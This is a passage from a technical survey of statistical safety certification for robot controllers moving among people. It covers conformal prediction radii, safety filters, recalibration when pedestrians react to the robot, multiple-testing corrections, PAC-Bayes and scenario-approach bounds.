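The owner can also use the separate bounds to calculate a bound for a different mix of traffic. If a building is crowded for 50% of crossings, moderately busy for 20% and quiet for 30%, the weighted sum of the three bounds is about 23%. This assumes that people in the new building behave like those in the test at the same density.

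### Turning prediction errors into a safety distance

A closed-loop test measures how often the robot fails, but it doesn't tell the robot how far to stay from a pedestrian. Split conformal prediction calculates such a distance from the past errors of a model that predicts where people will walk. It works as follows:

1. Train the prediction model on one set of recordings and set aside N others.
2. For each held-out recording, compare the predicted and actual positions at every time step. The recording's score is the largest error over all steps and all pedestrians.
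3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest as the radius r. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. In a new crossing, draw a circle of radius r around every predicted position. Over time, these circles form a tube around each pedestrian's predicted path.
5. Plan a path that stays outside every tube, with any extra clearance that the safety rule demands.

If the new crossing comes from the same distribution as the recordings, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so it is at most r with probability at least 1 − ε. When the score is at most r, every pedestrian stays inside the tube for the whole crossing, and a robot that stays outside the tube can't hit anyone.

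With 200 recordings and ε = 5%, r is the 191st smallest score. If that score is 1.1 m and the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people, it has to stay at least 1.6 m from every predicted position. The guarantee doesn't require an accurate prediction model, but a poor one produces a wide tube.

The required rank can't be higher than N, so the method needs at least 1/ε − 1 recordings. The minimum is 19 for ε = 5%, with r equal to the largest score, and 99 for ε = 1%. With fewer recordings, the only valid radius is infinite.

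Lindemann and colleagues instead calculated a separate radius for each step and divided ε among the steps. With ε = 5%, a 60-step run then needs at least 1,199 recordings. They had 1,500 recordings for their 60-step CARLA test, but divided ε by 30 rather than 60 because of the limited data.

Using the largest error avoids this division, but it gives the same radius for the next second as for ten seconds ahead, when predictions are much worse. Dividing each error by the typical error at that look-ahead time gives circles that start small and grow as the robot looks further ahead.

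The robot can also update its predictions and replan at every step. In a test by Lindemann and colleagues with three simulated pedestrians, replanning reduced the average cost from 414 to 367 because the robot no longer had to avoid the wide circles from its first predictions.

### A guarantee for one calibration set

The probability of 1 − ε is an average over both the calibration recordings and the new crossing. But a company may record pedestrians once and use the resulting radius for thousands of crossings. If the recorded pedestrians were unusually predictable, the radius will be too small in all of those crossings.

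Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use a known formula for how much coverage varies between calibration sets. With probability 1 − δ over the calibration recordings, the share of future crossings that the tube covers is at least the δ-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − v and v, where v is (N + 1)ε rounded down. For ε = 5%, 19 recordings give 95% coverage on average, but one calibration set in twenty gives a tube that covers less than about 85% of crossings. With 200 recordings, one in twenty gives less than about 92%.

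The engineer can get a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets by using a higher-ranked score as the radius. The calculation is the same as for the VaR bound, with the prediction error as the cost and τ = 1 − ε. Covering at least 95% of crossings with 95% confidence requires the 196th smallest of 200 scores instead of the 191st. The minimum number of recordings rises from 19 to 59, the same as for a failure-free test at ε = 5%.

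### What the tube leaves uncertified

The tube guarantee covers only collisions. A robot can avoid every tube by waiting at the entrance until its 60 s run out, but in the hall that counts as a failure. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem. Crowds make it worse because people fill more of the hall and are harder to predict. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 works, attributes the poorer predictions to limited sensor coverage, the number of obstacles and limited computing power.

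Hu tested very wide margins on a simulated quadcopter flying through a crowd under a learned controller. A safety filter that allowed for the worst possible obstacle motion eliminated all 39 collisions, but the share of completed flights fell from 95.5% to 83.1%. A collision bound alone would not show this drop. The tube does not bound crossing time either.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot goes exactly where the plan puts it. A stochastic controller or a slipping wheel can carry the robot into the tube, so the engineer has to add a margin for these errors. In the CARLA test, the planner's simple model of the car didn't match the simulated car, so Lindemann and colleagues let the planner relax the distance constraint when necessary. The formal guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover that experiment.

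Finally, a safe plan may not exist. The proof by Lindemann and colleagues assumes that the planner finds one at every step, but a new prediction region can cover the robot's only route. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) presents a planner designed to avoid this. In one simulated run with three pedestrians, a standard conformal planner classified the destination as safe at the start and unsafe two steps later, while the new planner classified it as safe throughout. The new planner's prediction regions contained 973 of 1,000 test trajectories, and the target was 90%.

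Each time Hu's filter approves an action, it saves a backup manoeuvre that ends somewhere the robot can stop safely. If no new plan passes the safety check, the robot carries out the saved manoeuvre.

A closed-loop test covers all these cases without separate proofs, because any crossing that ends in a collision or a timeout counts as a failure, whatever caused it.

### Safety filters for learned controllers

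A learned controller usually maps observations directly to actions, so an engineer can't simply add a tube to its planning problem. A safety filter instead checks the controller's proposed actions and changes those that look dangerous. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) presents such a filter for already trained controllers.

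At each step, the system predicts the other agents' paths and simulates the original controller over the next seven steps. A second network receives this planned path, the predictions and the conformal radii. It was trained to stay close to the planned path while avoiding the circles around the other agents.

They tested the filter in 1,000 simulated runs with four other agents:

| Controller | Collisions | Timeouts | Mean time to goal |
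|---|---|---|---|
| GA3C, a learned controller | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| GA3C with the filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| ORCA, a more cautious rule-based controller | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| ORCA with the filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

The filter reduced GA3C's collisions by 80%, and both controllers timed out less often. A filter that assumed normally distributed errors instead of using conformal prediction kept larger distances and took 10.1 s on average.

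The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The network learns to avoid the circles because training penalises it for entering them, but nothing forces it to avoid them in a new situation. Strawn and colleagues also had too few calibration recordings. They had 1,000, but the method divides ε among all the steps of a run, so with ε = 1% and 80 steps it needs at least 7,999 to give a finite radius.

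The test runs provide a more reliable guarantee. Ten collisions in 1,000 independent runs give a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.7% on the collision probability. If timeouts also count as failures, the bound on the failure probability is 2.7%. Both bounds hold even if the filter sometimes lets the robot enter a circle, but only for the simulated agents in the test.

*CrossSafe* (2026) points to related work that applies conformal prediction to the errors of the learned filter itself, rather than to errors in predicting pedestrian paths.

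### Why a new controller invalidates the old radius

Conformal prediction assumes that people in a new crossing behave like those in the recordings. Lindemann and colleagues make this explicit by assuming that the robot's actions don't change the distribution of pedestrian paths. They consider this approximately true for a car that drives conservatively.

People react to the hall robot, so a radius computed from recordings of them may no longer be right once the robot changes its route. Suppose recordings made while the robot passed close to people give a radius of 1.1 m. The new controller uses this radius and takes a wider route. People now react to the robot in a different place, which changes the prediction errors, so 1.1 m may be the wrong radius. New recordings would give a different radius, which would change the route again.

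Interaction can make the predicted regions too large or too small, as Binny and Dixit found in simulations of two and three vehicles. They collected data from interacting vehicles, calibrated the regions once and then measured how often a vehicle's true position fell outside its predicted region. With two vehicles, only 0.3% of predictions missed, against an allowed 15%, so the regions were much too large. With three vehicles that all used such regions, 40.4% missed, against an allowed 10%.

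The vehicles' paths suggest a reason. In the two-vehicle test, the other vehicle stayed closer to its reference path once the robot kept its distance, which probably made it easier to predict. In the three-vehicle test, the other vehicles strayed about three times as far from their reference paths as before.

Strawn and colleagues checked for interaction by grouping test runs according to how close the agents came to one another. The prediction errors looked almost the same in the three groups where agents came within 3.5 m. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because the check didn't compare how people move around the old controller and the new one.

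### Inflating the radius before each update

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) avoids the circularity by limiting how much people's behaviour can change from one controller to the next. The method proceeds in rounds, and in round j the robot uses a plan based on radius rⱼ.

1. Start with a radius r₀ known to be large enough for the first plan.
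2. Run the current plan n times and record how people move.
3. Calculate the radius mⱼ that would have been enough for these runs.
4. Increase mⱼ to allow for the way people may react to the next plan.
5. Make the next plan with this larger radius, and repeat.

Step 3 uses the DKW gap η from the cost bounds to set the measured radius mⱼ, which is the sample quantile of the prediction errors at level 1 − ε + η. With ε = 10%, δ = 5% and 1,000 runs, this level is 93.9%. The binomial VaR bound would need only about 91.6%, so this step is more cautious than necessary.

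Step 4 relies on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much one quantity can change for each unit of change in another. Here, the constant β limits how far a pedestrian's path can move when the robot's actions change:

largest change in any pedestrian's position ≤ β × largest change in the robot's actions

If β is 0.5 m per m/s of speed change and the new plan differs from the old one by at most 0.4 m/s, no pedestrian's position changes by more than 0.2 m. The prediction errors can then grow by at most 0.2 m, so a measured radius of 1.1 m becomes 1.3 m.

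The difficulty is that the robot can't know how much its plan will change until it has chosen the new radius. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that is large enough for the plan it produces. A quicker one uses a second Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the plan changes for each metre of change in the radius. Let g = βL. The new radius must then satisfy

rⱼ₊₁ ≥ mⱼ + g |rⱼ₊₁ − rⱼ|

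If g is below 1, the smallest solution is

- rⱼ₊₁ = (mⱼ + g rⱼ) / (1 + g) if mⱼ ≤ rⱼ
- rⱼ₊₁ = (mⱼ − g rⱼ) / (1 − g) if mⱼ > rⱼ

Suppose the hall robot starts with a radius of 2 m, measures 1.1 m and has g = 0.25. The next radius is (1.1 + 0.25 × 2)/1.25 = 1.28 m. If the next round also measures 1.1 m, the radius falls to about 1.14 m. The robot gets closer to people in small steps, each of which leaves a margin for their reaction.

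If the planner finds a feasible plan after an update, that plan is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − δ. The error rates δ add up over the updates, so with δ = 5%, the total after 19 updates is 95%. A guarantee that covers all the plans together therefore requires dividing δ among the updates.

### How well inflation worked in simulation

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away as the car approaches. The prediction model left out this reaction and predicted that the pedestrian would keep walking straight. The target was for the pedestrian to stay inside the tube in 90% of runs.

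| Method | Final radius | Share of runs inside the tube |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate and inflate every round | about 0.78 m | Met the 90% target throughout |
| Recalibrate without inflation | Settled after early changes | Fell almost to zero in early rounds, then recovered |
| Calibrate only once | about 0.54 m | Almost zero |

The smaller radius allowed a more direct route, but the tube no longer contained the pedestrian. Recalibration alone worked once the robot's plan had nearly stopped changing. Until then, each new plan relied on data about how people had reacted to an earlier plan.

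In the second test, a quadcopter flew among five others, with g = 0.6. The radius started at 8 m, and the value measured in the first round was about 1.31 m, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. After a few more rounds the radius was about 1 m. The tubes' coverage stayed above 90%, and the quadcopter made better progress towards its goal.

This test is less informative about the value of inflation because none of the methods had a collision, even without it. The other quadcopters had been trained to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour. The proof that the radius settles also requires g to be below 1/3. The safety rule needs only g below 1, so the radius may well settle when g is 0.6, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

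If none of the 100 evaluation flights in a round ends in a collision, a Clopper–Pearson bound puts the collision probability of that round's controller below 3.0% with 95% confidence. The bound requires independent flights but no Lipschitz constants.

Those constants are the method's weakest point when the obstacles are people. A pedestrian deciding whether to pass on the left or the right may switch sides after a tiny change in the robot's path, and no moderate value of β allows such a switch. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the constants from data, but the guarantee then depends on the estimates. The method also assumes that the starting radius is safe, which the tester can check in a simulator by running the first plan and bounding its failure probability.

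### Recalibrating until the radius settles

Binny and Dixit also collect new data after each change, but they don't add a margin for the next reaction. They move the radius part of the way towards each new measurement:

new radius = (1 − γ) × old radius + γ × measured radius

where γ is between 0 and 1. The process stops when the radius barely changes. At that point the controller and people's reactions to it are consistent with each other, and the usual conformal guarantee applies. Before then, the method gives no safety guarantee, so the early rounds are better suited to simulation than to a hall full of people.

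Binny and Dixit's proof of convergence requires each change in the controller to cause a smaller change in the next controller. This resembles the condition on g, but they use it only to show convergence.

In the main comparison, each method used the same number of calibration recordings, either all at once or spread over several rounds. A third version also retrained the prediction model in every round.

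| Test and method | Predictions outside the region | Collisions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, calibrated once | 0.3% (15% allowed) | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles, recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two vehicles, recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, calibrated once | 40.4% (10% allowed) | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles, recalibrated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
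| Three vehicles, recalibrated and retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

With three vehicles, recalibration without retraining still missed on slightly more than the allowed 10% of predictions. When Binny and Dixit let it run for more rounds, the regions began to change again, so the apparent end point was unstable. The measure is also lenient because it counts individual predictions. One miss among hundreds of predictions in a run adds very little to the percentage, but it is enough to break a guarantee for the whole run.

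### Generating calibration data for the current conditions

People's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the controller, such as a denser crowd. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by generating new calibration data for the conditions the robot observes. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples. Given a measurable condition such as traffic density, the model produces artificial prediction errors typical of that condition, and the planner uses them to calculate a radius. This is similar to bounding each density level separately, but the model can also generate errors for conditions between those it was trained on.

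Because the generated errors won't exactly match the real ones, the radius needs an extra margin. Let κ be the assumed limit on the difference between the two distributions. In the simplest case, each real error is at most κ metres larger than a matching generated one, and adding κ to the radius is enough. Rahaman and colleagues estimate κ from a small amount of real data in two ways. One compares real errors directly with generated ones. The other calculates a limit from how accurately the diffusion model predicts the noise added to held-out real samples. The guarantee fails if the estimate of κ is too low.

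The experiment simulated two obstacles in a two-lane corridor. The measured condition was how fast the obstacles moved sideways. The diffusion model was trained on five environments, and the planner was evaluated on these and five others. Both ways of setting the extra margin met the 90% target in all ten. A radius from one fixed set of recordings led to frequent safety violations when the robot couldn't replan. Generated data without the margin also led to some violations.

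Each planning step took just under half a second to compute, including the time to generate 500 to 1,000 samples. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but their simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second. A robot that had to replan at that rate would need faster computation.

The method doesn't cover how people react to the robot, which Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work. If a new controller makes people step aside even though traffic density stays the same, the diffusion model would still generate errors based on people's old behaviour.

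### When each guarantee applies

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some methods for interacting agents give guarantees that hold after every controller update, while others give guarantees that hold only once the process has settled or only as a long-run average. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the calibration data to account for how the new controller was chosen.

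| Method | When the guarantee applies | Main extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lindemann and colleagues | In a new crossing | People don't react to the robot |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | After every update | Known Lipschitz constants and a safe first radius |
| Binny and Dixit | Once the radius has settled | Each change causes a smaller one |
| Rahaman and colleagues | Under the observed conditions | A correct limit κ on the model's error |
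| Hu | As an average over many updates | The assumed maximum acceleration is rarely too low |

Hu's filter adjusts its assumed limit on obstacle acceleration during the flight, raising it when obstacles exceed it too often and lowering it otherwise. In the long run, this keeps the share of times that obstacles exceed the limit close to the target, however they move and even if they react to the robot. The formula for this guarantee adds a penalty for the times when the limit is already at its maximum.

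An average of this kind is weak evidence about a particular crossing. A robot with a miss rate of 1% over a month could have almost all of its misses in the few hours when the hall is crowded.

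## Can the rollouts used to train or choose a controller also certify it?

The basic bounds assume that the tester fixes the controller before collecting the data. But developers usually run many versions, keep the one with the best record, and want to use that record to certify it. A bound computed from that record is too optimistic, even if every rollout was independent.

### The best of 100 identical controllers

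Vincent and colleagues explain the problem with a thought experiment in which a developer compares 100 candidates that are all the same controller. Each candidate gets its own rollouts and its own bound, and the developer picks the one with the lowest bound. This selects the luckiest batch of rollouts without improving the robot.

If each bound has exactly a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that all 100 hold is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The candidates share one true failure probability, so the lowest bound holds only if all the others do. A developer who reports the lowest bound as a 95% bound will be wrong more than 99% of the time.

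Suppose the hall robot's controller fails in 5% of crossings, and 100 copies of it make 200 crossings each. An average copy fails ten times, but the luckiest typically fails three times, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 3.8% on its failure rate, below the true 5%. At this failure rate, a single copy's bound is too low in 2.6% of tests, but the lowest of the 100 bounds is too low about 93% of the time.

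Confidence falls most when the candidates are identical. If one candidate always has lower costs than the others, luck plays no part in the choice and its bound keeps the original confidence. In general, the lowest of m bounds holds with probability at least (1 − δ)^m. The developer doesn't know how much the candidates differ, so a guarantee has to allow for the worst case.

### Correcting for the number of candidates

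The remedy is to compute each bound with a smaller error rate δ′, chosen so that all m bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ:

δ′ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

Statisticians call this the Šidák correction. The last column of the table shows how it changes the bound for a chosen candidate that failed 4 times in 200 crossings.

| Candidates | Chance that all the 95% bounds hold | Corrected confidence for each | Upper bound for 4 failures in 200 |
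|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.5% | 6.1% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.95% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 99.995% | 9.0% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only about 1.5 percentage points to the bound.

The formula assumes that every candidate has its own rollouts. Developers often run all the candidates through the same scenarios, which makes the comparison fairer but makes the errors dependent. Vincent and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, δ′ = δ/m, in that case. For 100 candidates and δ = 5%, it gives a δ′ of 0.0500%, which is only slightly stricter than the formula's 0.0513%.

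One experiment tested the correction on a simulated Shadow Hand, a robot hand that had to flip an egg-shaped object whose density and friction changed from run to run. A planner produced 20 fixed sequences of 100 actions. The experiment ran each sequence 30 times, bounded its VaR at τ = 0.7 with δ = 0.2, and picked the sequence with the lowest bound. The correction reduces the allowed error rate for each sequence from 20% to 1.1%, which moves the bound from the 24th to the 27th lowest of the 30 costs.

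In 500 repetitions, the corrected bound met its 80% confidence level. The uncorrected bound was too low in more than a fifth of the repetitions, although the 20 sequences were different.

Vincent and colleagues point out that Cleaveland and colleagues discuss choosing the least risky of several controllers without mentioning this correction. Cleaveland and colleagues ran each of six controllers 50,000 times, so the correction would have made little difference to their bounds, but it matters much more with 30 runs each.

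### Fresh rollouts for the winner

A simpler remedy is to choose the controller with one set of rollouts and certify it with another. After comparing 100 candidates on 200 crossings each, the developer runs 200 new crossings with the winner. If it fails four times, the upper bound on its failure probability is 4.5%, regardless of how many candidates there were. The new crossings add 1% to the 20,000 already run.

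The chosen controller will probably do worse in the new test. In the example with identical copies, the chosen copy failed three times in the comparison but would be expected to fail about ten times in the next 200 crossings.

The developer can run the fresh test only once without a correction. If the winner fails and the developer then tests the runner-up, the bounds must again be corrected for the number of candidates. The correction on the original data has the advantage of making all 100 bounds valid together, so the deployer can later choose a different candidate for any reason, such as lower energy use.

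The correction also requires m to count every candidate considered, including those discarded early. A developer who discards 280 of 300 versions after a quick look at their rollouts, and then compares the remaining 20 on the same rollouts, must set m to 300. Training is even harder to account for, because every training step uses rollouts to choose new network weights, and the weights can take an unlimited number of values. Correcting for that many candidates would make the bound useless.

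### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the number of candidates with a measure of how much the data have changed the developer's choice. *PAC-Bayes Control* applies this theory to robots as follows.

1. Before seeing any data, choose a probability distribution P₀ over controllers, called the prior. For a neural network, it can be a bell curve over each weight.
2. Collect n training environments, each drawn independently from the distribution that the robot will face. An environment includes everything outside the robot, such as the obstacles, the start position and gusts of wind.
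3. Use these environments to learn a new distribution P, which gives more probability to controllers that did well.
4. Before each deployment, draw a controller at random from P.

"Bayes" is a little misleading here, because P doesn't have to follow from Bayes' rule and P₀ doesn't have to be a correct belief. The bound still holds if P₀ is a poor prior, but it is looser.

The bound needs a measure of how far P has moved from P₀. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a finite list of controllers,

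KL(P‖P₀) = the sum over all controllers i of P(i) ln[P(i) / P₀(i)]

It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and grows as P concentrates on controllers to which P₀ gave little probability. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training environments, every learned distribution P satisfies

average true cost ≤ average training cost + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

Both averages are over controllers drawn from P, and the cost must lie between 0 and 1. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the formula bounds the failure probability. The bound holds for all P at once, so the developer can search for the P that minimises the right-hand side. This search penalises distributions that fit the training environments well only by moving far from the prior.

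### Why the KL divergence appears

Luo, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove a related bound in *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, and the same reasoning also applies to failure counts.

1. Fix one controller before seeing the data. Let q be its true failure probability and q̂ its failure rate in training. Give it the score exp(λ(q − q̂) − λ²/(8n)), where λ is a positive number, also fixed in advance. The score is high only if the training data made the controller look much better than it is. Its average over possible training sets is at most 1.
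2. Average the scores of all controllers, weighted by P₀. Since the data had no influence on P₀, this combined score also averages at most 1.
3. Like the gambler's money in the betting bounds, the combined score therefore has a chance of at most δ of reaching 1/δ.
4. The learned distribution P may favour exactly those controllers that the data flattered. A standard inequality limits how much this can matter: the average of λ(q − q̂) − λ²/(8n) under P is at most KL(P‖P₀) plus the logarithm of the combined score.

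Together, the steps give a margin of (KL + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n). The version in *PAC-Bayes Control* doesn't require choosing λ in advance, but this adds a factor of 2√n inside the logarithm.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 50 possible settings for the hall robot's controller. The prior gives each a probability of 2%. After trying all 50 in the same 1,000 simulated halls, the developer gives the four best settings 25% each. The average training failure rate of these four is 2%. Then

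KL = 4 × 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.02) = ln 12.5 ≈ 2.53

With δ = 1%, ln(2√1,000/0.01) is about 8.75, so the margin is √(11.28/2,000), or 7.5 percentage points. The bound on the failure probability is 9.5%.

Like Hoeffding's inequality, this formula gives the same margin however rare failures are. A tighter version uses the KL divergence a second time, to compare the failure rates themselves. The bound is the largest q for which

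q̂ ln(q̂/q) + (1 − q̂) ln[(1 − q̂)/(1 − q)] ≤ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

In the example, this reduces the bound from 9.5% to 4.9%. *PAC-Bayes Control* uses the looser formula to guide the search for P and the tighter one to compute the final certificate.

For comparison, 20 failures in 1,000 fresh crossings would give a Clopper–Pearson bound of 3.3% at the same 99% confidence. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 candidates, the bound would be 4.1% for any setting that failed 20 times in training. PAC-Bayes is therefore a poor choice for a short list of candidates. It becomes useful when the controller has continuous settings or network weights, so there are too many candidates to count.

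### How tight the guarantees were

In the main simulation in *PAC-Bayes Control*, a wheeled robot drives at a fixed 2.5 m/s among 20 to 40 cylinders. It measures distances along 20 rays and turns away from whatever is close. A run lasts five seconds and fails if the robot hits something. Because its speed is fixed, the robot can't succeed by standing still.

The controllers were 50 versions of a simple steering rule with different settings. This table gives upper bounds on their failure probabilities at 99% confidence, with estimates of the true values from 100,000 new environments.

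| Training environments | Guaranteed average failure probability | Estimated true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

With 1,000 training environments, the PAC-Bayes bound guarantees a collision-free rate of at least 87.9%, or a failure rate of at most 12.1%. A fresh test of 1,000 runs with the expected 88 failures would have given a failure bound of about 11%, so reusing the training data loosened the bound by only about one percentage point in this case.

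The results were weaker for a version with ten continuous steering parameters. After training on 100 environments, its failure probability was guaranteed to be at most 22.4%, while the true value was about 7.5%. Testing it on another 100 environments would typically have given an upper bound of about 17%. For a robot arm whose neural network chose where to grip an object, training on 2,000 objects gave a guaranteed success rate of at least 70.6% on new ones.

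The same method gave a small drone, the Parrot Swing, a guaranteed collision-free rate of 88.6% from 1,000 simulated environments. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights through new environments. This agrees with the guarantee but confirms it only weakly, since two failures in 20 are compatible with a failure probability of up to 28% at 95% confidence.

The cylinders in the wheeled robot's simulation did not move during a run, and apparently the drone's obstacles didn't either. The theory allows moving obstacles, because an environment can include each pedestrian's random features. But the developer has to know how every controller in the distribution would have performed in each environment, which requires a simulator in which people react rather than replayed recordings.

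*PAC-Bayes Control* also handles random dynamics by treating disturbances such as wheel slip as part of the random draw that produces the controller. Training can't change the distribution of these disturbances, so they add nothing to the KL divergence.

### One controller or an average over many

A PAC-Bayes bound of 4.9% on the failure rate applies to the average over controllers drawn from P. Suppose 95% of the draws give a controller that fails in 1% of crossings, and the other 5% give one that fails in 70%. The average is about 4.5%, so the bound holds. If the robot draws a new controller before every crossing, its long-run failure rate is 4.5%. But a company that draws one controller and installs it in all its robots has a 5% chance of choosing one that fails in 70% of crossings.

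If the average failure rate is at most 4.9%, no more than 49% of draws can give a controller that fails in 10% or more of crossings. This limit is of little help to someone who has to approve a particular robot.

Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, use a less common bound that applies to a single drawn controller θ. For a cost between 0 and J_ub,

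true cost of θ ≤ training cost of θ + (1/λ) [ln(P(θ)/P₀(θ)) + ln(1/δ)] + λ J_ub² / (8n)

The training cost of θ alone replaces the average training cost. The KL divergence, an average over all controllers, becomes the logarithm of the factor by which training made θ more likely. As before, λ must be fixed in advance.

In the hall example, the probability of each of the four remaining settings rose from 2% to 25%, so the logarithm is again 2.53. With λ = 240 and δ = 1%, the margin is 6.0 percentage points. If the drawn setting failed in 2% of training runs, its failure probability is at most 8.0%.

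The 99% confidence in this statement accounts for randomness in both the training data and the draw of the controller. A developer who draws ten controllers and keeps the best one needs to correct the guarantee for this additional selection.

Boroujeni and colleagues also use a family of neural-network controllers that keep the system stable for every choice of weights, so an unlucky draw of weights can't make the robot unstable. Stability here means that disturbances of limited total energy can't make the robot's movements grow without limit. This requires a known model of the dynamics, and a stable robot can still hit someone. To tighten the bound, they suggest learning the prior from data. The bound then has to use other data, which partly returns to splitting the data into two sets.

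Both this method and *PAC-Bayes Control* need a maximum cost. Boroujeni and colleagues use a smooth function to map unbounded costs into a fixed range, which has much the same drawback as clipping. Luo and colleagues keep the original cost, the sum of squared state errors and control efforts. They assume limits on how fast the state can grow and on how often large disturbances occur, rather than a maximum cost. They concede that the resulting constant can be very conservative for systems that may be unstable. Their bound again applies to the average over the learned distribution, so it doesn't certify a single controller drawn from that distribution.

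If a developer can run more rollouts, it is easier to draw the controller first and then test it. The controller is fixed once drawn, so the new rollouts give a Clopper–Pearson bound on its success probability. PAC-Bayes makes most sense when environments are scarce, for instance when each one is a scan of a real building and holding some back would make training noticeably worse.

### The scenario approach

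Control engineers have another way to certify a design with the data that produced it. In the scenario approach, the designer samples n scenarios and looks for the cheapest design that meets the requirement in all of them. The main theorem applies to convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable and costs no more than the same blend of their costs. If the design has d adjustable numbers, called decision variables, then

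Pr[q > ε] ≤ Bin(d − 1; n, ε)

Campi and Garatti proved this in 2008. The right-hand side is also the chance that a fixed controller with failure probability ε fails at most d − 1 times in n rollouts. A design with d decision variables therefore needs as many scenarios as a fresh test that allows d − 1 failures, even though the design fails in none of them. These are the numbers for ε = 5% and 95% confidence:

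| Decision variables | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 2 | 93 |
| 5 | 181 |
| 10 | 311 |
| 10,000 | about 203,000 |

Finding the smallest radius that covers the prediction errors in every recording of pedestrians is an example with one variable. The guarantee on this radius needs 59 recordings, the same number as for the conformal radius that holds for most calibration sets.

The number of variables, d, matters because at most d scenarios determine the solution of a convex problem. Removing any of the others would leave the design unchanged. If a new scenario breaks a design based on n scenarios, solving again with it included would make it one of the scenarios that determine the solution. Since all n + 1 scenarios come from the same distribution, the chance of this is at most d/(n + 1). For ten variables and 311 scenarios, the average failure probability is therefore at most 3.2%.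 By the theorem, the failure probability of this particular design is below 5% with 95% confidence.

This theorem doesn't apply to neural networks, because blending the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi extended the theory to non-convex problems in 2018 by replacing d with the number of scenarios that turn out to determine the solution. The resulting bound is looser. With 1,000 scenarios, ten of which determine the solution, the failure probability is at most 6.2% at 95% confidence, compared with 1.6% for a convex problem with ten variables. A trained network may also depend on nearly every scenario, in which case the bound is of little use.

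Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, apply scenario optimisation to a safety certificate rather than to the network's weights. The certificate is a barrier function, which is positive in states from which the controller behaves safely and negative elsewhere. They use linear barrier functions, so the number of decision variables should depend on the certificate, not on the size of the network.

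One method computes two certificates from the same trajectories, one with a strict tolerance for violations and one with a looser tolerance. It calls states that only the looser certificate accepts "tentatively unsafe". A generative network then produces more states of this kind, and the controller trains on them. On standard simulated tasks, training on these states improved the guarantee more than random disturbances or random exploratory actions did.

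The generated states are useful for training but can't count towards a bound on q, because they are deliberately harder than the states the robot will normally meet. The extra training also changes the controller, so the old certificates no longer apply and the developer has to compute new ones from new trajectories.

### Training on failures

Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, build this cycle into an automatic procedure with a fresh test at the end of each round.

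1. Train a neural-network controller on a small set of scenarios.
2. Test it on new scenarios drawn at random from the full distribution.
3. If any run breaks a safety limit or falls short of the promised performance, add the failed scenarios to the training set and train again.
4. Stop when the controller passes a complete test without a failure.

Adding the failed scenarios, called counterexamples, to the training set makes it harder than the real distribution, so the training success rate no longer estimates q. The certificate is based on the new scenarios in the last test. With ε = δ = 1%, it gives 99% confidence that the controller breaks a requirement in at most 1% of scenarios.

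*SMC-ES* applied the safety part of the test to 25 published, pretrained controllers for simulated walking robots, and only six passed. Its own controller for the Humanoid, the hardest of these robots, also passed. The certificate allows a failure probability of up to 1%, so the paper overstates this result when it describes it as a guarantee that the robot never falls.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) extends the loop to also enlarge the set of states from which the robot can start. This set begins as a small region proved safe using a simplified linear model. After each successful test, the method stretches the region in one direction and tries to train and verify a controller for the larger region. If this fails, it returns to the last verified controller and stretches the region in another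 direction.

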